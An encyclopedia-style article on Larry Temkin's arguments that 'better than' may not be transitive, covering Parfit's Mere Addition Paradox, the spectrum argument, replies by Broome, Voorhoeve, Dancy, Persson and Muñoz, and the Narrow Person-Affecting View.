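# Larry Temkin on essentially comparative value and whether "better than" is transitive

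## Two arguments against the transitivity of "better than"

Larry Temkin is an American moral philosopher who has written mainly on equality and on how to compare the goodness of outcomes. In papers from 1987 onwards and in the book *Rethinking the Good* (2012), Temkin examined the principle that whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A must also be better than C. Most philosophers and economists take this principle for granted, but Temkin described several cases in which it conflicts with judgments that most people find obvious. The debate that followed belongs to value theory, the part of philosophy that asks what makes outcomes good or bad and how they compare. Economists have joined the debate because much of their theory assumes the principle.

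### What transitivity is and what rests on it

Philosophers call this principle Transitivity: if B is better than C, anything better than B is also better than C. "Better" here means better all things considered, with every relevant factor given its due weight. Many relations, such as "taller than", are transitive. Others, such as "beats", are nontransitive, meaning that they do not always carry over in this way. Team A can beat team B, and B can beat C, while C beats A. Temkin's early papers use the word "intransitive" instead, but Erik Carlson points out in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* that a strictly intransitive relation never carries over, and nobody claims that about betterness. The failures at issue are betterness cycles, series of outcomes in which each is better than the next and the last is better than the first.

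People rely on Transitivity whenever they narrow down a list. Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste*, imagines a buyer choosing among seven cars. The buyer compares two, drops the worse one, compares the winner with the next car, and after six comparisons has found the best. This works only if no discarded car can be better than a later winner. If A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, each car is worse than one of the others, so the buyer has no more reason to drop B than to drop A.

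Scoring outcomes by how good they are also requires Transitivity. "Is a higher number than" is transitive, so scores can match the outcomes' goodness only if "better than" is transitive too. Alex Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, a critical notice of Temkin's book, thinks the more serious problem concerns choice. Someone who accepts a betterness cycle thinks every option in it is worse than another, so they cannot follow the rule of never choosing a worse option. Transitivity is also an axiom of expected utility theory, which ranks risky options by the probability-weighted average value of their results. Game theory, decision theory and much of modern economics build on this theory.

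### The Mere Addition Paradox

The older of the two arguments comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped the modern study of how to compare populations of different sizes. On the scale used here, a lifetime wellbeing of 100 is an excellent life, and anything above 0 is worth living. The argument compares three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | First million people | Second million people | Total (millions) | Average |
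|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | do not exist | 100 | 100 |
| A+ | 101 | 50 | 151 | 75.5 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 160 | 80 |

A+ seems better than A, since everyone who exists in A is slightly better off in A+ and the extra million people have lives well worth living. (In Parfit's original version, the first million stay at 100, and the judgment is only that A+ is not worse than A. The extra point here supports the stronger judgment that A+ is better.) B seems better than A+, since it has a higher total, a higher average and perfect equality. By Transitivity, B is then better than A. But many people who compare A and B directly think A is better, because a second million people at 80 does not seem to make up for the first million losing a fifth of their wellbeing. This judgment forms a cycle with the first two.

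Giving up the preference for A over B seems less attractive once we repeat the steps. From B, we again add as many people at half B's level, raise B's original people slightly, and then equalise everyone at four fifths of B's level. Each round doubles the population and cuts wellbeing by a fifth. Ten rounds from A produce about a billion people at level 11, and twenty produce about a trillion at a level just above 1. If every round is an improvement, Transitivity makes the trillion better than the original million. Parfit called the general form of this result the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living would be better. The arithmetic works the same way if we start with ten billion people instead of one million.

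Simple theories avoid the cycle by rejecting one of the judgments. Ranking populations by total wellbeing puts B first and A last, and implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Ranking them by average wellbeing puts A first, but makes A+ worse than A, even though no one from A is worse off in A+ and the added people have good lives. Both results are uncomfortable. In *Intransitivity and the Mere Addition Paradox*, Temkin (1987) drew a more radical conclusion from Parfit's assumptions, that "all things considered better than" is not transitive.

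### The spectrum argument

The spectrum argument can concern a single life, so it need not involve the oddity of comparing outcomes in which different people exist, which a sceptic could blame for Parfit's puzzle. Stuart Rachels, another American philosopher, devised it in 1993 after reading Temkin's 1987 paper, and Temkin credits him with its basic structure.

Temkin introduces the argument to audiences with two questions. Would it be better for you to suffer a pain of some intensity for some time, or a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long? Nearly everyone chooses the shorter, slightly worse pain. In the second question, you will live for a very long time and get fifteen mosquito bites every month. Would it be better to add one more bite each month, or two years of excruciating torture that has no lasting effects and that a pill will make you forget? Nearly everyone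 chooses the extra bite, however long the life.

The answers conflict. Suppose a series of lives begins with the two years of torture, and in each successive life the pain is slightly milder but lasts several times as long. By the answer to the first question, each life is better than the next. Eventually the pain is equivalent to one extra bite a month over most of a very long life. If "better than" is transitive, the life with torture is better than the life with sixteen bites a month, which nearly everyone denied in answering the second question.

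Two general principles, which Temkin calls Standard Views, lie behind these answers. According to the First Standard View, which covers neighbouring members of the series, a gain in number can outweigh a loss in quality if the difference in quality is small enough and the difference in number large enough. The Second Standard View covers the two ends. It says that when one harm or benefit is very serious and the other trivial, virtually no number of the trivial ones outweighs a fairly small number of the serious ones. "Number" can mean years in one life or people in a population, so the argument does not depend on extremely long lives. Richard Kraut, in a review of *Rethinking the Good*, illustrates the argument with one of Temkin's examples about depression. Having ten people severely depressed six days a week seems less bad than having fifty people nearly as depressed five days a week.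 If fifty seems too few, the number can be two thousand. After enough such steps, the series ends with an enormous number of people who feel "pretty down" once a month, which seems far better than the outcome with the ten.

The argument resembles the old puzzle about baldness, in which losing a single hair never makes anyone bald, yet a man who loses all his hair is bald. Kraut thinks Temkin successfully answers the charge that the two share a fallacy. One can solve the puzzle by saying that losing a single hair sometimes does make a man bald, but that gives no reason to doubt that two thousand cases of a slightly milder depression are worse than ten of a slightly more severe one. Voorhoeve objects more effectively that the Standard Views are too vague to yield the contradiction, since "sufficiently" and "virtually any number" could mean almost anything. Voorhoeve also notes that a plainer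 claim could replace the Second Standard View, namely that curing one young person of a terminal illness is better than curing any number of people of a headache.

Temkin estimates that over 95% of the thousands of people in these audiences give the expected answer to each question. At the 2012 lecture in Barcelona on which the article draws, everyone in an audience of about forty gave the expected answer to the first question, and all but one did to the second. If both of Temkin's estimates are right, at least 90% of his listeners hold both judgments. But he based these estimates on informal polls, and people who attend philosophy lectures are not a representative sample of the public.

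### Broome's objection and Carlson's repair

Temkin's first question leaves open how much milder the next pain is, and a mathematical objection starts from there. Voorhoeve and Binmore (2003), in *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox*, likened the spectrum argument to the ancient paradox in which Achilles never catches the tortoise. An endless series of steps, each smaller than the last, need not cover much ground. John Broome, a philosopher who trained as an economist, gives an explicit example. Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, lets q stand for the quality of something and t for its quantity, and supposes that its value is

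v = qt/(t + 1).

The fraction t/(t + 1) climbs towards 1 as t grows but never reaches it. More quantity therefore always adds value, yet the value of an item never quite reaches its quality. Start from quality 10 in quantity 1 and reduce quality one point at a time:

| Quality q | Quantity t | Value v |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | 4 | 6.4 |
| 7 | 11 | 6.42 |
| 6 | any | always below 6 |

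Each of the first four items is better than the one before. Quality 6 cannot continue the series, because no quantity of it is worth as much as 6.42. A smaller reduction works, since quality 6.5 in quantity 78 is slightly better than quality 7 in quantity 11. In general, one can move to any quality q′ between the current value v and the current quality, provided the new quantity exceeds v/(q′ − v). The series of improvements therefore never has to stop, but it never gets down to quality 6. No amount of quality 5 or below matches the first item, whose value is 5.

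For pains, q is intensity and v is badness. A slightly milder pain is then always worse if it lasts long enough, some mild pains are never as bad as a short agony however long they last, and "worse than" is still transitive. So the intuition that more quantity can always make up for some loss of quality is consistent with the intuition that no quantity of low quality can outweigh high quality, although the two seem to conflict. According to Broome, both Temkin and Parfit had overlooked this.

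Parfit later objected that such a ranking of populations makes each additional person add less value than the last. Broome answers that the ranking fixes only which outcomes are better than which. The numbers used to represent it are largely arbitrary, and one can choose them so that every additional person at a given level counts equally until the population reaches a trillion trillion. The added value must shrink beyond some population size, but that size can be as large as one likes.

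Carlson accepts that Voorhoeve and Binmore found a gap but argues that it is easy to close. The claim that a slightly milder but much longer pain is worse has two readings. On the weaker reading, for every pain there is some small reduction in intensity that extra duration can outweigh, but its size may differ from pain to pain and shrink towards nothing. On the stronger reading, the same small reduction works for every pain on the scale. A finite number of these equal steps then leads from torture to a mosquito bite, and the contradiction with Transitivity returns. Carlson finds the stronger reading just as plausible as the weaker one.

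Broome's formula satisfies only the weaker reading. The formula lets extra quantity make up for a loss of quality only if the loss is smaller than q/(t + 1). This limit is 5 points for the first item in the table, about 0.58 for the fourth, and only 0.08 for an item of quality 6.5 and quantity 78.

Carlson offers a second repair for those who insist on the weaker reading. People can probably tell apart only finitely many intensities of pain, and a series that moves down through finitely many levels must reach the bottom. Broome agrees that when quality comes in separate steps, the formula no longer provides a way around the argument. A theorem about populations by the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius relies on such steps. But Broome considers the assumption of separate steps idiosyncratic. It is much less idiosyncratic for felt pain than for the quality of a whole life, so Carlson's second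 repair is stronger for the torture case than for the Repugnant Conclusion.

Someone who wants to keep Transitivity must now deny one of two claims. The first is that a lifetime of extra mosquito bites is always better than two years of torture. The second is the fixed-size version of the claim about neighbouring pains. Denying it means holding that, somewhere on the scale, there is a pain that is worse than a barely milder one even if the milder one lasts a million times as long. Temkin's poll does little to show which denial is harder to accept, because an audience that agrees about "a slightly milder pain", with no figures attached, might not agree at every point on the scale.

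### Doubts about the intuitions

The defender wants a reason to distrust one of these judgments that does not simply appeal to Transitivity. Voorhoeve (2007), in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example*, looked for one in psychology. When two options differ on two dimensions but are nearly alike on one, people tend to focus on the other and give it too much weight. Neighbouring pains in the spectrum are nearly alike in intensity and far apart in duration, so people overweight duration. At the two ends, the contrast between torture and an insect bite draws attention to intensity. Separate research has found that people give surprisingly little weight to how long a painful episode lasts when nothing directs their attention to it. The same person could thus use one standard for the steps and another for the ends without a good reason for switching.

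In his 2012 book, Temkin replies by asking which judgment Voorhoeve would give up. If −597 on a numerical scale of pain is agony, would Voorhoeve really choose a pain of −596 for four years over a pain of −597 for two? Voorhoeve answers that a series of such steps, each doubling the duration, would end with a mild pain lasting longer than the age of the universe, and that nobody has trustworthy intuitions about such a life. He also doubts that a being with a psychology like ours would remain the same person, with the same self-interest at stake, over a span far beyond a normal lifetime.

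A reasonably short series needs bigger steps. Temkin had suggested that seven might be enough to lead from one year of torture to 128 years of mosquito-bite discomfort, just as seven two-inch steps lead from a very short man to a very tall one. Voorhoeve objects that Temkin gives no support for the analogy, and the figures back up the objection. Doubling from two years to 128 takes six steps, so each step has to remove about a hundred of the 597 points. It is not at all obvious that −597 for two years is better than −497 for four. Voorhoeve does not say which judgment is mistaken, only that the research makes at least one of them suspect. The reply is strong against the version about one life, but the point about lifespans does not apply to the version with many people living at the same time.

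There is little evidence about what the public thinks, and it fits Temkin's 95% badly. In *The Tyranny Puzzle in Welfare Economics*, Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) ran a questionnaire experiment with respondents in London and Norway about gains and losses, some as small as £1, among people with incomes of £50,000 and £10,000. They were interested in two forms of "tyranny". The first gives the worst-off person absolute priority, however much everyone else loses. The second lets the worst-off person suffer for the sake of small benefits to many people who are already comfortable. Rejecting the first means allowing some adding up of benefits across people, and rejecting the second means limiting it, so someone who rejects both is close to holding both Standard Views. The study reports that a majority rejected both tyrannies, but Voorhoeve cites the same working paper as showing that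 only a minority held the combination Temkin needs. Both statements can be true if the majority that rejected one tyranny only partly overlapped with the majority that rejected the other. For example, if 60% rejected each, as few as 20% might have rejected both.

Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2022) put dilemmas about medical priorities to a representative sample of 389 people in the United Kingdom. An overwhelming majority gave answers that did not fit the usual principles for setting such priorities, which let a large enough number of very minor burdens outweigh one very large burden. These answers do not clearly support the Second Standard View, because they need not come from resistance to adding up small burdens. When the two groups were the same size, 44% of respondents also failed to give consistent priority to the more severely ill, a priority that hardly any philosopher disputes. Neither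 survey included a question about one person's pain over time.

Michael Huemer, an American philosopher who defends Transitivity, is more specific than Voorhoeve about where the error lies. People often judge how bad something is by how strongly they recoil from the thought of it, but that feeling does not grow in proportion to quantity. A billion years of pain does not feel a thousand times worse to contemplate than a million years, and a billion good lives do not seem a thousand times more attractive than a million. The feelings would be the same whether or not the value kept growing, so for Huemer they are no evidence that it stops. This counts against the judgments about the ends of the spectrum and the horror people feel at the Repugnant Conclusion, but not against the judgments about neighbouring pains. A tendency to underrate long durations would make people *less* willing to say that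 the longer pain is worse, and they say it anyway. Huemer's explanation also has less force against the preference for A over B in Parfit's paradox, because the difference between their populations of one million and two million is easy to grasp.

Temkin knows that defenders of total wellbeing offer such explanations, and he answers with more cases. A million years of flourishing human life seem better than any length of time in the condition of an oyster. No number of lollipop licks, each enjoyed by a different person, seems worth an innocent person's years of agony and lonely death. These cases show how widely we resist simply adding up wellbeing. But they all compare something intense with a vast quantity of something trivial, and Huemer's explanation predicts that intuition will go wrong in such comparisons, so they can do little to refute it.

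### Temkin's change of position

Temkin concluded in 1987, and again in a 1996 paper on the spectrum argument, that "all things considered better than" is not a transitive relation. In a passage from the 1996 paper that Carlson quotes, Temkin wrote that even if one of the general claims turned out to be false, some version of the counterexample was "almost undeniable".

*Rethinking the Good* draws a more cautious conclusion. Temkin now describes the earlier claims as "too strong, and hence misleading", and presents the cases as impossibility arguments, in which each premise is highly plausible but not all of them can be true. The premises of the spectrum argument include Transitivity and the two Standard Views. Temkin compares the predicament to that of a juggler with too many fragile balls, who can save one only by letting go of another. Kraut stresses that the book does not ask its readers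 to give up Transitivity, only to recognise that they must give up something they find obvious. Temkin expects no agreement for years on which premise that should be. The Essentially Comparative View is the book's account of how Transitivity could fail. On this view, the factors that matter in judging an outcome can change with the alternatives to it.

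## How value could depend on the comparison

Temkin contrasts the Essentially Comparative View with the Internal Aspects View, which holds that how good an outcome is depends only on its internal features.

### Scoring outcomes one at a time

The Internal Aspects View can be understood as a scoring procedure. We consider one outcome by itself and assess how well it does on each ideal, which is Temkin's word for a respect in which outcomes can be good or bad, such as equality, freedom or total wellbeing. We then combine these assessments into one overall score, giving each ideal its due weight and allowing for any interactions between ideals. In Temkin's illustration, an outcome might have 1,013 units of goodness. We score the next outcome in the same way and compare the two numbers.

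If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A's score is higher than B's, and B's is higher than C's. A's score is therefore higher than C's, so A is better than C, as Transitivity requires.

The procedure also supports two other principles. According to the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, how A compares with B does not depend on how either compares with a third outcome, C. This holds because we can work out s(A) and s(B) without considering C. According to the Principle of Like Comparability for Equivalents, if A and B are equally good, then B compares with any third outcome exactly as A does. This holds because equally good outcomes have the same score.

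Temkin thinks the reasoning also works if goodness is imprecise and each outcome gets a range, such as 1,003 to 1,023. Transitivity still holds if one outcome is better than another only when its whole range is higher. Like Comparability holds only if "equally good" means having the same range. If it meant only that neither outcome is better, outcomes with the overlapping ranges 1,003 to 1,023 and 1,015 to 1,035 would be equally good, but only the second would be better than an outcome with the range 990 to 1,010.

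### Where the derivation breaks

On the Essentially Comparative View, an outcome can have different scores in different comparisons. Let s(A|B) be A's score when the alternative is B. If A is better than B, then s(A|B) > s(B|A). If B is better than C, then s(B|C) > s(C|B). We can join these inequalities only if s(B|A) equals s(B|C), which isn't guaranteed. Even if they are equal, the scores of A and C could change when we compare them with each other. Like Comparability can also fail because scores can change between comparisons. The Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives fails only if scores depend on the whole set of available outcomes. If they depend only on the two outcomes being compared, a third doesn't affect how those two compare.

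Scores that change with the comparison need not produce a cycle, and Toby Handfield argues that comparative value gives no good reason to abandon Transitivity. But the view lets Temkin accept both halves of the spectrum argument. When we compare neighbouring pains, we roughly multiply intensity by duration, and the longer pain comes out worse. When we compare torture with mosquito bites, we instead ask which would seriously damage a life. The two Standard Views are then compatible, although together they conflict with Transitivity.

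Temkin thinks the most plausible versions of several familiar ideals have this comparative structure. They include utility, which concerns how much wellbeing there is; maximin, which ranks outcomes by how well off their worst-off people are; and the Narrow Person-Affecting View, which judges outcomes by how particular people fare relative to the available alternatives. They also include the Pareto principle, on which one outcome is better than another with the same people if it is better for at least one of them and at least as good for everyone else. Since it covers only outcomes with the same people, it can apply to A and B but not to A and C. Temkin counts any principle of limited scope that behaves this way as essentially comparative.

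### Equality in the Mere Addition Paradox

In earlier papers, Temkin also treated equality as comparative and used this to explain Parfit's paradox. When A+ is compared with A, the inequality between the original and the added people in A+ seems harmless, because it arises only from adding people with good lives who would otherwise not exist. When A+ is compared with B, that inequality seems bad, because the same two million people exist in B and are equally well off.

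Suppose that, leaving inequality aside, A scores 100, A+ scores 105 and B scores 95. These scores represent overall goodness, not total wellbeing, so B can score less than A. Suppose also that inequality takes 20 points off A+ when we compare it with B, but none when we compare it with A.

| Comparison | Scores | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A+ with A | 105 and 100 | A+ |
| B with A+ | 95 and 85 | B |
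| A with B | 100 and 95 | A |

Only the treatment of inequality changes between comparisons, and this is enough to produce a cycle. If inequality counted in every comparison, A+ would always score 85 and be worse than A. If it never counted, A+ would always score 105 and be better than B. Either way, Transitivity would hold and one of the three judgments would be false.

The philosopher Michael Weber argues that equality is not comparative. The case for ignoring the inequality in A+ relies on its being worse for no one. But discrimination can make one situation more objectionable than another even if no one is worse off, and Weber sees no reason why equality should be different. Temkin's own work strengthens this objection, since he has argued that bringing down the best-off can improve equality without making anyone better off. In conversation with Weber, Temkin accepted that the general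 principle is false but said that reasoning of this kind is sometimes persuasive, which does not explain why it should be persuasive here.

Still, discrimination is an imperfect analogy because it is unjust, whereas Parfit assumes that no injustice produced the inequality in A+. Even if Weber is right, the added wellbeing in A+ might outweigh the inequality and make A+ better than A. The cycle would then need a different explanation.

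### Origins and alternatives

Jonathan Dancy (2005), in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, objects that Temkin conflates two claims. The first is that inequality is not bad if it came about through the addition of people. The second is that inequality is not bad if the alternative is that those people do not exist. The two are easy to confuse in Parfit's paradox, because A is both the outcome from which A+ arises and the alternative to it. But only the second claim threatens Transitivity. How A+ came about stays the same whatever we compare it with. If this origin makes the inequality not bad, A+ still scores 105 when compared with B, and the cycle disappears.

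Dancy finds the same mistake in Temkin's argument about maximin. Temkin imagines that the worst-off groups die of old age and that the lives of the remaining group get worse. The worst-off people may now be better off than the worst-off were before, but it seems absurd to call this an improvement. The example shows that looking only at who is alive at the end leaves out something important. It does not show that value depends on alternatives, because we can score a whole history on its own.

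Temkin conceded that people's identities are, in one sense, internal features of an outcome, but insisted that on the Internal Aspects View they cannot affect how good it is. Dancy is right that the view does not need this restriction, because deriving Transitivity requires only that an outcome's score stay the same in every comparison.

Dancy does think alternatives sometimes matter. The explorer Wilfred Thesiger crossed the Empty Quarter, a desert in Arabia, by camel at a time when no car could make the journey. He wrote that if a car could have done it, going by camel would have been a stunt. Dancy finds this attitude rational, because whether something is a stunt depends on whether there was a much easier way to do it.

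Temkin's argument from principles of limited scope does not rely on origins, so it needs a separate answer. Dancy considers three outcomes and six principles, the last of which applies only when comparing A with C. On the first five principles, A scores a total of 9, B 6 and C 2. On the sixth, A scores −2 and C scores 10. A therefore beats B by 9 to 6, and B beats C by 6 to 2, but C beats A by 12 to 7. Dancy responds by giving B a zero on the sixth principle and counting all six principles in every comparison. The totals are then 12 for C, 7 for A and 6 for B, which ranks C first, A second and B last.

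This solution works if a principle gives each outcome its own score, but not for the Pareto principle, which compares two outcomes person by person without scoring either separately. Dancy accepts that a person-affecting view with this structure depends on alternatives, but rejects it as a peculiar way to interpret concern for people. The objection about origins does not apply to Temkin's later Narrow Person-Affecting View, because its definition explicitly refers to how the same people would fare in the available alternatives.

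### Fixed values without Transitivity

Daniel Muñoz argues in *Sources of Transitivity* that fixed values are not enough to secure Transitivity, although Temkin and Dancy both treat them as enough. Temkin's derivation relies on three claims: that the better outcome is the one with the higher value, that an outcome's value does not change with the comparison, and that values can be ranked like numbers on a line. The first two are enough to make value internal, but Transitivity does not follow without the third.

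Muñoz shows this with a version of Condorcet's voting paradox in which three people must all have the same snack. All that matters is how good each snack is for each person.

| Snack for everyone | Goodness for Alan | Goodness for Betty | Goodness for Chico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Bananas | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Cherries | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose that goodness for each person is a separate dimension of value, and that one value is higher than another if it is higher on most dimensions. The value of choosing apples is then the list (10, 0, 1), whatever the alternative. Apples beat bananas because they are better for Alan and Chico. Bananas beat cherries because they are better for Alan and Betty. Cherries beat apples because they are better for Betty and Chico. This is a betterness cycle, even though no value changes and every dimension counts equally in every comparison. Adding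 up each row would avoid the cycle, with totals of 11, 7 and 3, but values can be internal without being additive.

Temkin's 1987 paper contains a similar example about dice. One die has the faces 6, 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, another has 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, and a third has 6, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3. The first tends to beat the second, the second tends to beat the third, and the third tends to beat the first, although the numbers on the dice never change.

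Muñoz does not believe majority rule is the right way to combine values. Even if apples were a million times better for Alan, majority rule would still rank cherries higher, by two dimensions to one. Muñoz looks for a more plausible rule and applies it to a spectrum of 100 populations. The first contains 10¹¹ people at level 100. Each later population is ten times as large and one level lower, so the last contains 10¹¹⁰ people at level 1. Each population has two fixed scores, one for average wellbeing and one for total wellbeing. If two populations' averages are less than 99 points apart, the one with the higher total is better. Otherwise, the one with the higher average is better. Each population is then better than the one before it, but the first is better than the last.

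The rule is still crude, since it ranks the population at level 2 above the first population but the much larger one at level 1 below it. A lower threshold would only move this sudden change to another point in the series. It is also doubtful that the rule belongs to the Internal Aspects View. Under the rule, total wellbeing decides some comparisons and has no effect on others, which fits Temkin's description of the Essentially Comparative View.

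Muñoz answers that the scores never change. The vast total in the last population is still a good thing about it, even when it doesn't affect the ranking. But Muñoz admits that the difference may be one of notation, if two theories that rank every pair of outcomes the same way are the same theory. So majority rule is clearly internal but implausible, and it is less clear that the more plausible threshold rule is internal.

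Muñoz treats cycles in person-affecting views in a similar way, by leaving a gap in the score where someone does not exist. Suppose three worlds have the scores (10, –, 5), (5, 20, –) and (–, 5, 20) for Alan, Betty and Chico, and that we compare any two worlds using only the scores of people who exist in both. The first world is then better than the second because it is better for Alan, the second is better than the third because it is better for Betty, and the third is better than the first because it is better for Chico.

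### Differences too small to matter

Ingmar Persson (2014), in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of "Better/Worse than"*, accepts the comparative explanation for equality but not for the spectrum argument. The same two factors, intensity and duration, matter in every comparison of pains, so Persson looks for an explanation in the pains themselves. Their badness depends on their other features, and two pains can be exactly equally bad even if they differ in those features, provided the difference is too small to matter.

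Suppose three pains result from one, two and three units of physical stimulation, and that a person feels a difference only when the stimulation differs by at least two units. The first pain feels exactly like the second, and the second feels exactly like the third, but the third hurts more than the first. Now suppose the pains last 60, 59 and 58 seconds. The second is better than the first because it feels the same and ends sooner, and the third is better than the second for the same reason. But the third may not be better than the first, because it hurts more and is only two seconds shorter.

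In *Reply to Persson*, Temkin (2014) answers that on an internal view, the intensity of the middle pain must have a fixed value. The first and third pains differ in this value, so the middle one cannot match both. Either one of the judgments of sameness is mistaken, like an optical illusion, or the value of the middle pain changes with the comparison, which makes the explanation comparative. Temkin adds that the steps in the spectrum argument are large enough to notice, so differences too small to feel do not explain our judgments about them.

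Persson had anticipated the first point. The middle pain falls into two overlapping ranges, one that includes the first pain and one that includes the third, so it can match both without changing. But two pains can fall within a shared range without having the same value. If two pains have exactly the same value, anything that differs in value from one must differ from the other too. Muñoz, who also thinks internal values can produce cycles, finds Temkin's reply to Persson persuasive.

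Temkin allows that a nontransitive version of the Internal Aspects View may be possible, but complained in 2014 that no one had offered "even the broadest sketch" of one. Muñoz's lists of scores are such a sketch. So fixed values guarantee Transitivity only if we also assume something about how they combine, such as that we add them up or that they all lie on a single scale. Anyone who assumes that values can be ranked like numbers already assumes that their ranking is transitive, so someone who doubts Transitivity has the same reason to doubt that assumption.

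## The Narrow Person-Affecting View

Of the ideals that Temkin considers comparative, the Narrow Person-Affecting View is especially hard to express in fixed scores.

### Temkin's principle

Independently existing people are those who exist in every outcome open to choice. They may be alive now, have lived in the past, or be certain to be born whatever we do. Dependently existing people exist in some of the outcomes but not in others. According to Temkin's principle, when we assess outcomes we should:

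1. want independently existing people to be as well off as possible, and
2. ignore dependently existing people, except that we should want to harm them as little as possible.

An outcome harms a dependently existing person only if that same person would be better off in another available outcome. The size of the harm is how much better off they would be in the available outcome that is best for them. Suppose a couple can remain childless or have a particular child, whose wellbeing would be either 60 or 80. Remaining childless harms no child. Having the child at level 60 harms the child by 20 points, but only because level 80 was possible.

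The principle extends a remark by the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote in 1973 that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Temkin adds that if we are going to create a particular person, that person's interests count as much as anyone else's. Parfit had described a different narrow view in 1984, but later told Temkin that Temkin's version was more plausible.

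On the Wide Person-Affecting View, how well people fare also matters, but not which people they are. Temkin finds this view hard to define precisely, but he suggests that it ranks an outcome as better if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other outcome, even if the two contain different people. An outcome with more people is also better if each person in the smaller population can be matched with someone in the larger one who is at least as well off, at least one of these matches is better off, and the extra people have lives sufficiently worth living. On the Impersonal Total View, only the total amount of wellbeing matters.

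### The planets example

Temkin compares these views by imagining ten billion people, group A, who live on one planet at level 1000. They could settle a second planet, and their choice of planet would affect who is born there and how well off everyone is. Each possible new group would also have ten billion people.

| Outcome | Group A | New group | Total wellbeing (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1000 | none | 10 |
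| III | 600 | B at 600 | 12 |
| IV | 1100 | C at 800 | 19 |
| V | 800 | C at 1100 | 19 |
| VI | 800 | D at 1100 | 19 |

On the Impersonal Total View, III is better than I because its larger population makes up for everyone's lower wellbeing. On both person-affecting views, III is worse than I. On the Wide View, IV and V are both better than I, because in each of them ten billion people are at 1100 and the other ten billion have good lives. The people at 1100 in V are not the original ones, but this makes no difference on the Wide View.

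On the Narrow View it does make a difference. If the choice is between I and IV, IV is better, because group A is the only group that exists in both outcomes and its members are better off in IV. Group C is worse off than group A, but IV does not harm its members, because they do not exist in I. If the choice is between I and V, I is better, because group A is better off in I and the good lives of group C do not count in favour of V. If the choice is between IV and V, the two are equally good, because both groups exist either way and one gains exactly what the other loses. But if IV is better than I and I is better than V, Transitivity requires IV to be better than V.

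VI has the same levels of wellbeing as V, but group D replaces group C. Group D does not exist in IV, so only group A exists in both IV and VI. Its members are 300 points better off in IV, so IV is better than VI. V and VI are equally good because group A is at 800 in both and neither outcome harms its new group. So IV is as good as V, and V is as good as VI, but IV is better than VI. This also violates Like Comparability.

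### Two outcomes or three

Compared in pairs, the outcomes in the Mere Addition Paradox form a cycle. A+ is better than A because the first million people rise from 100 to 101 and A+ does not harm the people it adds. A is better than B because the first million fall from 100 to 80 in B. The same people exist in A+ and B. The first million lose 21 points each in B and the second million gain 30, so B is better than A+ if we weigh gains and losses equally.

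It also matters here which people are at each level. If half of the original people fell to 50 in A+, and new people took their places at 101, the levels in A+ would be the same as before. But the original people would lose a combined 24.5 million points, so A+ would be worse than A on this view.

The ranking also changes when all three outcomes are available. A person's shortfall in an outcome is the difference between their wellbeing there and their wellbeing in the available outcome that is best for them. If they do not exist in the outcome, their shortfall is zero. Temkin does not say exactly how to weigh different people's interests, so suppose that every point of shortfall counts equally. The first million do best in A+, at 101, and the second million do best in B, at 80.

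| Outcome | Shortfall of first million people | Shortfall of second million people | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 0 | 1 million |
| A+ | 0 | 30 million | 30 million |
| B | 21 million | 0 | 21 million |

When all three outcomes are possible, A is best, B second and A+ worst. A+ is better than A when they are the only options, but worse when B is also possible, because the added people could then have been at 80 instead of 50. This ranking does not depend much on weighting everyone's losses equally. A is better than B whatever the weights, and A+ is better than A only if a point lost by the first million counts more than thirty times as much as a point lost by the second million.

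The same thing happens with the planets. When I, IV and V are all available, the total shortfall is 1 trillion in I and 3 trillion in each of the others, so it is best for group A to stay as it is. If VI replaces V, IV has no shortfall and is best.

Ranking all the options together therefore avoids the cycle that comes from comparing them in pairs. Arrhenius (2022) notes in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* that a cycle would make every available act wrong if an act is right only when no alternative has a better outcome. The dispute about coherence is partly about whether rankings made in different choices can be combined into a real cycle.

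*The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) proves that even a very limited extension of the Pareto principle to changing populations produces cycles. This counts against the suspicion that the pairwise cycles arise only because the outcomes have too few people in common. Three-person cycles of the kind Temkin described in 1987 might prompt that suspicion, since each comparison in them rests on a single person.

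On the Narrow View, a series of improvements can form a cycle in which almost all the same people exist from one outcome to the next. Imagine a world with 1,000 people at levels 1, 2, 3, up to 1,000. In the next world, the person at level 1,000 does not exist, everyone else is one point better off, and a new person exists at level 1. On the Narrow View this is an improvement, because it is better for all 999 people who exist in both worlds. We can repeat the step with just 1,001 possible people if each person who drops out returns at level 1 one step later. After 1,001 improvements we are back at the original world. Every world in the series has the same levels of wellbeing, so the total and wide views rank them all as equally good.

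### Infinite populations

A critic could say that in each of those steps, the loss of a life at level 1,000 cancels out the small gains to everyone else. Temkin gives an example without this loss, but it requires infinitely many people.

In outcomes O1 and O2, one person lives on each of an endless series of planets, each at a different time. All of them have lives so bad that it would be better for them never to have existed.

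| Outcome | Planet 1 | Planet 2 | Planet 3 | ... | Planet 21 | Planet 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | −1 | −2 | −3 | ... | −21 | −22 |
| O2 | −11 | −12 | −13 | ... | −31 | −32 |

If the two outcomes contain different people, or if each person would live on the same planet in both, O1 seems at least as good as O2 and probably better, since the life on each planet is ten points less bad. Now suppose the person who lives on planet 1 in O2 would live on planet 21 in O1, the person on planet 2 would live on planet 22, and so on. The first person is at −11 in O2 and −21 in O1, and everyone else in O2 would also be ten points worse off in O1. O1 also contains twenty further people, on planets 1 to 20, whose lives are not worth living. O2 now seems clearly better, although the level on each planet is the same as before and only who would live where has changed.

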